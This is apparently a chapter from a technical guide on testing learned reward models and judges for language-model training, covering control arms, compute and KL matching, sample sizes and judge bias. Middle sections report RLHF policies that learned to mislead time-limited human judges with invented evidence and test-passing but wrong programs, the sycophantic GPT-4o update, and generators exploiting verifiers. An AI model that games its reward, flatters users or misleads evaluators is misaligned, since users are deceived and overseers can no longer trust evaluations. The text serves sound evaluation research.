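The new judge was better than the simpler judge by most measures. On the policy's own answers during training, its AUROC was 0.956, compared with 0.943 for the simpler judge, and its calibration error was about half as large. When only one of eight answers was correct, the new judge ranked that answer first 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the simpler judge.

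After 100 steps, its policy was 1.3 points ahead of the simpler judge's policy, but the interval ran from −0.5 to 3.1. After 50 steps, the simpler judge's policy had been 0.9 points ahead. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore make no claim about which judge trains the better policy. When they evaluated one checkpoint twice, they got 74.85% and 73.90%, which is noise of similar size.

One reason for the small difference is that in 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong. Those groups offered almost nothing to learn, so better ranking could help only in the other 43%. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar case from another study, in which a checker classified answers far more accurately than a standard rule-based checker, but the policy trained with it scored only 0.8 points higher.

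Two scores may differ in quality even when an experiment does not resolve the difference. To interpret such a result, developers need to state the *smallest effect of interest* before the experiment. Suppose they would ignore any difference below 2 points. The interval for the difference between the new judge and the answer key, −1.75 to 1.50, lies within 2 points of zero, so the two arms are equivalent for their purposes, as far as one seed can show. The interval for the difference between the judges includes both zero and values above 2, so the experiment does not show whether that difference is large enough to matter.

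### Choosing the control arms

For a learned score, a full experiment would include the following arms.

| Arm | What a comparison with the new score's arm estimates |
|---|---|
| Starting policy, with its best simple prompt | Everything that training added |
| Shuffled score | The value of matching scores to the right answers |
| Cheap heuristic, such as length or format | The value of the score beyond an obvious feature |
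| Established score | The improvement over what developers could already use |
| Gold reward, where available | The remaining shortfall from a reward without scoring errors |

Shuffling the scores usually makes a better control than tossing a coin. Developers score the answers, then randomly reassign the scores among the answers to the same prompt, with a new shuffle each time. The egg answers A, B, C and D might get 0, 2, −1 and 1 instead of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The rewards for each prompt keep their average and spread, but no longer indicate which answer is better. Coin-toss rewards also lack that information, but their spread could differ from that of the real scores, which would affect how fast a policy learns.

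The heuristic arm measures the gains that a much simpler reward could achieve. In the five-arm experiment, the policies trained on the new judge and on the answer key both wrote answers about 25% longer than before. Agnihotri and Kapoor take this as a sign of real learning because the answer key produced the same change. That is reasonable, but an arm rewarded only for length would show how much of the gain longer answers alone could produce. If a score's training data favour several simple features, developers can fit a small formula based on length and formatting to the same labels and use it as the heuristic.

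Training with the established score needs as much tuning as training with the new one. If developers try ten learning rates for their own score and use default settings for the other, the comparison also measures the effect of tuning. The gold arm isn't a strict upper limit, since training with a learned score was sometimes faster than training with the gold score in experiments by Razin and colleagues.

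Results from one policy are rarely enough to support a general claim. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that train a policy use a Qwen model. They recommend testing more than one model family and including both random and format rewards as baselines.

### Equal compute and equal KL

To match compute, all arms should use the same prompts, the same number of samples and the same number of updates, but this leaves out the time spent on scoring. In the five-arm experiment, scoring with the new judge took 146 of the 340 seconds in each step, so a reward that took no time to compute could have run about 75% more steps in the same time. Comparing arms after equal steps shows which score improves the model more per sample, but the choice of which score to use should be based on a comparison at equal total time, including scoring.

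Arms trained with the same penalty β can still end up at different KL divergences. Doubling every score moves the optimum as far as halving β does, even though it adds no information. With the same β and number of steps, one arm may still be improving while another has passed its peak. Agnihotri and Kapoor used the same β throughout but don't report how far each policy moved.

A matched comparison can work like this:

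1. Save checkpoints often in every arm.
2. For each checkpoint, draw answers to a common set of prompts and estimate the KL divergence per answer.
3. Plot independently judged quality against KL, and compare the arms at distances that all of them reached.

Divergence per token would be a misleading measure here if answer lengths differ. When two policies have the same divergence per token, one that writes 1,056 tokens per answer has 26% more total divergence per answer than one that writes 837.

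KL matching removes part of the reward's effect from the comparison, because the reward affects how far a policy moves. If one score lets a policy move twice as far before quality falls, a comparison at short distances will miss that advantage. Developers should therefore also report the comparison at equal compute. A shuffled-score arm may never move as far as the others, and the matched comparison then covers only the distances that arm reaches.

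### Training curves and checkpoint choice

Reporting only a final figure can hide a reversal, as the two judges' results at 50 and 100 steps show, or a collapse that happens only in some runs. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which 5 of 10 seeds collapsed, mostly into empty outputs, while training against a judge on maths problems. If half of runs collapse, one run has a 50% chance of missing the problem, and five runs have about a 3% chance. Developers should therefore publish the whole curve for every seed, including failed runs.

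Choosing the best checkpoint from the curve biases the result upward. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of the ten results will be about 1.5 points too high on average. If developers report the best checkpoint for the new score and the last one for the control, selection alone gives the new score an advantage of about 1.5 points.

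The remedy is to choose checkpoints on a separate validation set, with the same rule for every arm, and to use the final test set only once. The validation measure must not be the score under test, because over-optimisation can inflate that score. Reporting the last checkpoint's result as well shows how much the improvement depends on stopping at the right time.

### How many comparisons does a 55% win rate need?

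Suppose judges compare one answer from the new policy with one from the control on each of n different prompts. If the policies are equally good, the expected win rate is 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 55%, with a 5% false-alarm rate, developers need

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 780.

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. With 384 comparisons, the margin of error is 5 points, so the observed win rate would have to reach 55% to count as significant. If the true win rate were 55%, that would happen only about half the time. Detecting a true win rate of 52% would take about 4,900 comparisons.

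This calculation concerns two finished policies. It doesn't establish whether training again would give the same result, because prompts and training seeds are separate sources of error. Testing on more prompts measures these two policies more precisely, but estimating how much policies vary under the same reward requires more training runs.

Suppose developers train S pairs of policies, with one policy from each arm in every pair, and compare all pairs on the same P prompts. The variance of the average win rate is approximately

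variance = (variance between runs)/S + (variance between prompts)/P + (remaining variance)/(S × P).

In the table, the true win rate is assumed to vary with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between pairs of runs and 20 points between prompts. The remaining variation in the measured win rate comes from chance in the individual comparisons. Detecting a 5-point advantage with 80% probability requires a standard error of at most about 1.8 points.

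| Pairs of runs | Prompts | Comparisons | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 800 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 160 | 800 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 40 | 800 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 800 | 4,000 | 1.7 |

With one pair of runs, even 10,000 prompts can't bring the error below 3 points. Twenty pairs don't help either with only 40 prompts. The last design barely reaches the target, and only if developers already know how much results vary between runs. If they estimate that variation from five pairs, the multiplier for a 95% interval can rise from 1.96 to as much as 2.8.

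The same reasoning applies to the small differences between the two judges, which Agnihotri and Kapoor say would take three seeds per arm to resolve. But if runs vary by one point, detecting a true difference of 1.3 points with 80% probability would take at least ten seeds per arm, even with unlimited problems.

To evaluate one finished score, developers can keep it fixed and repeat only the policy training with different seeds. To claim that a *method* of building scores is better, they also need to retrain the score each time, since two reward models from the same recipe can have different faults.

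## What can a successful training run still miss?

A controlled experiment can show that the information in a learned score improved the trained policy's results on the measure the developers chose. The answers may still be no better, because whoever judged them can make mistakes too. The gain may also not recur with a different policy or a longer training run.

### A judge with the same errors as the score

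Judges are often language models or reward models trained on the same kind of data as the score. If the people who labelled that data favoured confident answers, training on the score makes the policy sound more confident, and the judge then rates its answers higher because it learned the same preference.

We can estimate the effect by splitting the noise in the earlier Gaussian model into two independent parts:

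score = true quality + shared error + own error

judge's rating = true quality + shared error.

Suppose true quality has a variance of 1 and the score contains two independent errors, each with a variance of 0.5, one of which also affects the judge's rating. When selection raises the score by one point, true quality rises by an average of 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.50 points. The judge's rating rises by an average of (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 points, which overstates the gain in quality by 50%.

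This judge ranks 80% of random pairs correctly. Another judge might make much larger errors, with a variance of 2, that are independent of the score's errors. It would rank only 70% of pairs correctly, but its ratings would rise by the correct 0.50 points on average. Choosing the judge with the higher accuracy would therefore be a mistake when measuring the improvement, although the independent judge would need more ratings to give a precise answer.

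Hiring more annotators reduces random errors but not errors that most annotators share. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that annotators' inconsistency in two preference datasets biased ratings in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. A reward model and a judge fitted to such labels could both inherit the bias.

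### Approval without correctness

Human judges can share the score's errors as well. Suppose people approve a share h of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones. If a share c of the policy's answers is correct, then

approval = c × h + (1 − c) × f.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and human judges approve 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. They then approve 60% of all answers. If training only makes wrong answers more convincing, so that judges approve 60% of them, overall approval rises to 70% although no more answers are correct. Developers might try to correct for the judges' mistakes by using the approval rates for correct and wrong answers to calculate how many answers are correct. But if they measured the rate for wrong answers before training and still use 40%, they will conclude that 75% of the answers are now correct.

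*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training can have this effect. One policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Another wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. Both had about 7 billion parameters and were trained with PPO.

For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on human judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. In a pilot study, people checked programs with 2.4 simple tests on average, so this reward approximated how they checked.

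The researchers then paid 35 people to judge answers to the questions and 10 students to judge programs, with higher pay for correct judgements. The judges had three minutes per question and could read the passage, or ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. In all three settings, correctness barely changed, but approval rose.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, in points | Error rate of judgements, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
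|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

(An error rate above 50% on a two-way choice doesn't mean that people did worse than guessing. If a judge answered "unsure" about a correct answer, the researchers counted it as an error.)

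After training, the policy argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence. One wrong program passed all four tests that a judge wrote for it, but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The judges spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy, so they weren't trying less hard.

As a control, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained policies on actual correctness. Correctness rose, and approval of wrong answers increased much less, which suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the effect, not PPO itself. The control is less conclusive on the question-answering task, because rewarding the right choice does not improve the argument for it, and people often found the arguments unconvincing.

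### Did the reward have enough information?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that ordinary RLHF would produce these results. They found in the code that the reward models for the questions never received the passage, so they could not check an answer against it. The policy usually received only the beginning of the passage. GPT-4o, which they used to check the shortened passages, judged that 86% to 88% lacked the information needed to answer the question. The policy could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly more often, though it could still learn to sound correct. In their reruns of the original set-up, the policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

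They then gave the full passage to both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. With the general reward model, training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original result entirely to the missing information, but one of their own runs doesn't fully support this. When they kept Llama 3.1 and went back to the shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the new prompt must have made some difference. They also count a run as reward hacking only if accuracy falls. The original claim was that approval rises without a matching rise in correctness, which is compatible with accuracy staying near chance.

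Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programming.

The original team replied in the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said truncation is common in reinforcement-learning software, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people rarely have time to check a long source.

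The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often RLHF teaches a policy to mislead people. It is better evidence that when a reward can't detect factual errors, the policy may learn to make errors that people who have the facts but little time also miss. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related pattern in which more than 80% of answers got the evaluator's top rating after RLHF, but on political questions weasel words increased by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by about 6.1%.

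### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI doesn't say whether it trained a reward model on these ratings. Before the launch, tests on fixed datasets generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided that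 the positive results outweighed the testers' doubts.

The company's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, among other things, so the added reward and the user test drew on the same kind of reaction. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, both would favour a flattering model. Including more users in the test would have made the result more precise but would not have revealed this problem.

OpenAI is much less certain about the cause. Its "early assessment" is that several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, may each have contributed. It believes they together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says more simply that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither post reports a run that removed only the thumbs signal, so how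 much that signal contributed remains a conjecture.

OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), cites three employees who said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal channel to discuss that problem.

The investigation also reports that the late-March version OpenAI restored was among those that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called too sycophantic. An A/B test compares a new version with the current one, so it can't reveal a fault that both share. If each update is only slightly more flattering than the last, every comparison may look harmless.

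Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for users. In August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* claimed significant advances in minimising sycophancy. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes new evaluation sets that accompanied an update that October, including one for emotional reliance. These measures target a known fault and would not necessarily catch a different one.

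### Why a score can look worse after training

Even if the policy has really improved, a new test of the score may suggest that the score has deteriorated. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows how this happens with a verifier, a score that checks one part of a task. For example, an answer to a maths problem might count as a success only if it is correct and appears in a marked box. A perfect format checker gives 1 to every answer with a box and 0 to every answer without one. Developers then measure how well it separates successes from failures among 100 of the policy's own answers.

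| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, in a box | 30 | 65 |
| No box | 58 | 2 |
| Wrong, in a box | 12 | 33 |
| AUROC of the format checker | 0.91 | 0.53 |

The checker ranks every success above every answer without a box, but it gives wrong answers with a box the same score as successes, and AUROC counts each tie as half. Before training, the checker's AUROC is (58 + 12 × ½)/70 = 0.91. After training, it is (2 + 33 × ½)/35 = 0.53, close to chance. The checker is the same, but training has removed nearly all the failures it could detect.

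In general,

AUROC = (1 − q) × AUROC_own + q × AUROC_other,

where q is the share of failures that pass the part the verifier checks. AUROC_own compares successes with failures on that part, and AUROC_other compares them with all other failures.

The invented counts are close to the results of an experiment on GSM8K. DPO training raised the share of successful answers from 30.2% to 64.7% and q from 0.16 to 0.96. The AUROC of a learned format checker fell from 0.919 to 0.506, though its AUROC against answers without a box hardly changed (0.997 before and 0.995 after). A perfect checker's AUROC would also have fallen, from 0.922 to 0.519.

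The overall AUROC also becomes less informative about AUROC_own. Before training, an overall AUROC of 0.919 with q = 0.16 implies that AUROC_own is at least 0.90. After training, an overall AUROC of 0.506 with q = 0.96 is compatible with any value of AUROC_own from 0 to 1.

The worse of two verifiers can even get the higher overall figure. In a test on engine designs, a learned feasibility checker scored 0.532 on the outputs of a trained policy, while a perfect feasibility checker scored 0.515. The learned checker was slightly worse at recognising infeasible designs, but it picked up a little information about the other requirement, which accounted for nearly all failures after training.

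AUROC can also fall because the generator exploits the scorer, which is more worrying. In another experiment by Cieślak and Łubiński, the checker gave such a generator's designs a feasibility score of 0.9999, but only 1.8% of them were feasible. Developers can tell the two causes apart by calculating the AUROC separately for each type of failure. If it stays the same within each type, only the mix of failures has changed, but if it falls, the score works less well on the new outputs.

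A score for overall quality can also lose accuracy because the mix of comparisons changes, as the egg score did when training left mostly comparisons between A and B. This drop matters for the next run, which would have to learn from the comparisons that remain, but it does not show that the score was bad for the run that has just finished.

### Retraining on the improved policy's outputs

When a verifier appears to be failing, developers may be tempted to retrain it on new outputs, but this can make it worse. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this on programs for analysing heart recordings, where the verifier checked whether a program fitted a device's time and memory limits. The original verifier separated programs that met the limits from programs that exceeded them with an AUROC of 1.000.

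The verifiers were retrained on the improved policies' outputs, labelled by overall success. On outputs from the policies before training, their AUROC for the limits fell to 0.88 to 0.91 for neural networks and 0.52 to 0.57 for decision-tree models. When the retrained verifiers filtered 16 candidates, more of the selected programs broke the limits.

Retraining the verifier on correct labels for the limits themselves did not always solve the problem. In one of four settings, its AUROC still fell by 0.235 because the improved policy produced too few violations to learn from. Adding outputs from the original policy to the retraining data kept the AUROC at 1.000 in all four settings.

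These verifiers were small and checked a precise rule, and no policy was trained against the retrained versions, so the numbers may not carry over to large reward models. But keeping old failures in the retraining data takes little effort, and it guards against a loss of accuracy on them that tests on current outputs would miss. When outputs are relabelled during training, as advised earlier, the fresh ones should therefore supplement the old ones instead of replacing them.

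### Training a fresh policy with a finished score

A score that developers update alongside a policy may work only for that policy. In the egg question, suppose the policy has stopped giving the wrong answer D by the time people label most of the pairs. The score then learns to compare A with B, but the value it assigns to D is largely arbitrary. This doesn't harm the trained policy, which never gives D. But for a new policy that often gives D, D may be the highest-scoring answer.

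McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this with simulated agents with a known true reward. They first trained a policy and a learned score together, repeatedly collecting new comparisons of the policy's behaviour. They then froze the score, trained a new policy on it from a random start, and measured the true reward of both policies.

In one task, HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. The researchers trained the original policy alongside the score for between 1 million and 8 million steps, keeping the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they built ten scores and trained five new policies on each. More training made the original policies better but the new ones worse. A developer who judged the scores by the policies trained alongside them would have ranked the settings in the wrong order.

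With 8 million steps, nearly all the comparisons were between good runs. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the score therefore learned too little about poor and middling behaviour to guide an untrained agent. They did not test this hypothesis by adding poor runs to the data. The effect did not clearly appear in their simpler grid-like environments.

In one of those environments, the agent earned reward for staying in an inner room. The original policies rarely left it, so the data hardly constrained the score outside. Some new policies left the room, received spuriously high scores, and earned almost no true reward. With the average of five reward models as the score, every new policy did at least as well as the original one. Averaging had made almost no difference to the original policies, so tests on those alone would not have shown the benefit.

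A language model does not start from random behaviour, so the outputs of a fresh copy of the same starting policy would usually be closer to the score's training data than the behaviour of a robot that starts by acting randomly. The risk is greater when developers use the score to train a weaker model or one from another family, where mismatched reward models have given poor PPO results.

The length of training may also matter. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* froze its corrected rewards and used them to train new policies with different random seeds. The new policies were close to optimal in traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic simulation. But in glucose monitoring, performance deteriorated when training ran for many more steps than the researchers had used while correcting the reward, so they advise keeping the number of steps the same.

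### What a single setting supports

A test that uses one starting policy, one training method and one training length mainly supports a claim about the policy it produced. Developers need more evidence to make broader claims.

| Claim | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The finished policy gives better answers to similar prompts | None, if the judges' errors are independent of the score's |
| The same training would work again | Runs with other seeds |
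| The score can train other policies | New runs with the frozen score, from weaker and stronger starting policies and another model family |
| The score works with another training method | A run with that method |
| Longer training would be safe | Independent judgements of checkpoints beyond the planned stopping point |
| The score can guide another round of training | Labelled pairs from the newly trained policy, sorted by type of failure |

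Not every developer needs all of this. McKinney and colleagues point out that a developer who only wants a policy for the environment it trained in can keep the policy and discard the score. But a developer who publishes a reward model for others to use is making a claim about policies that don't exist yet, and should at least report what happened when a fresh policy was trained on the frozen score.
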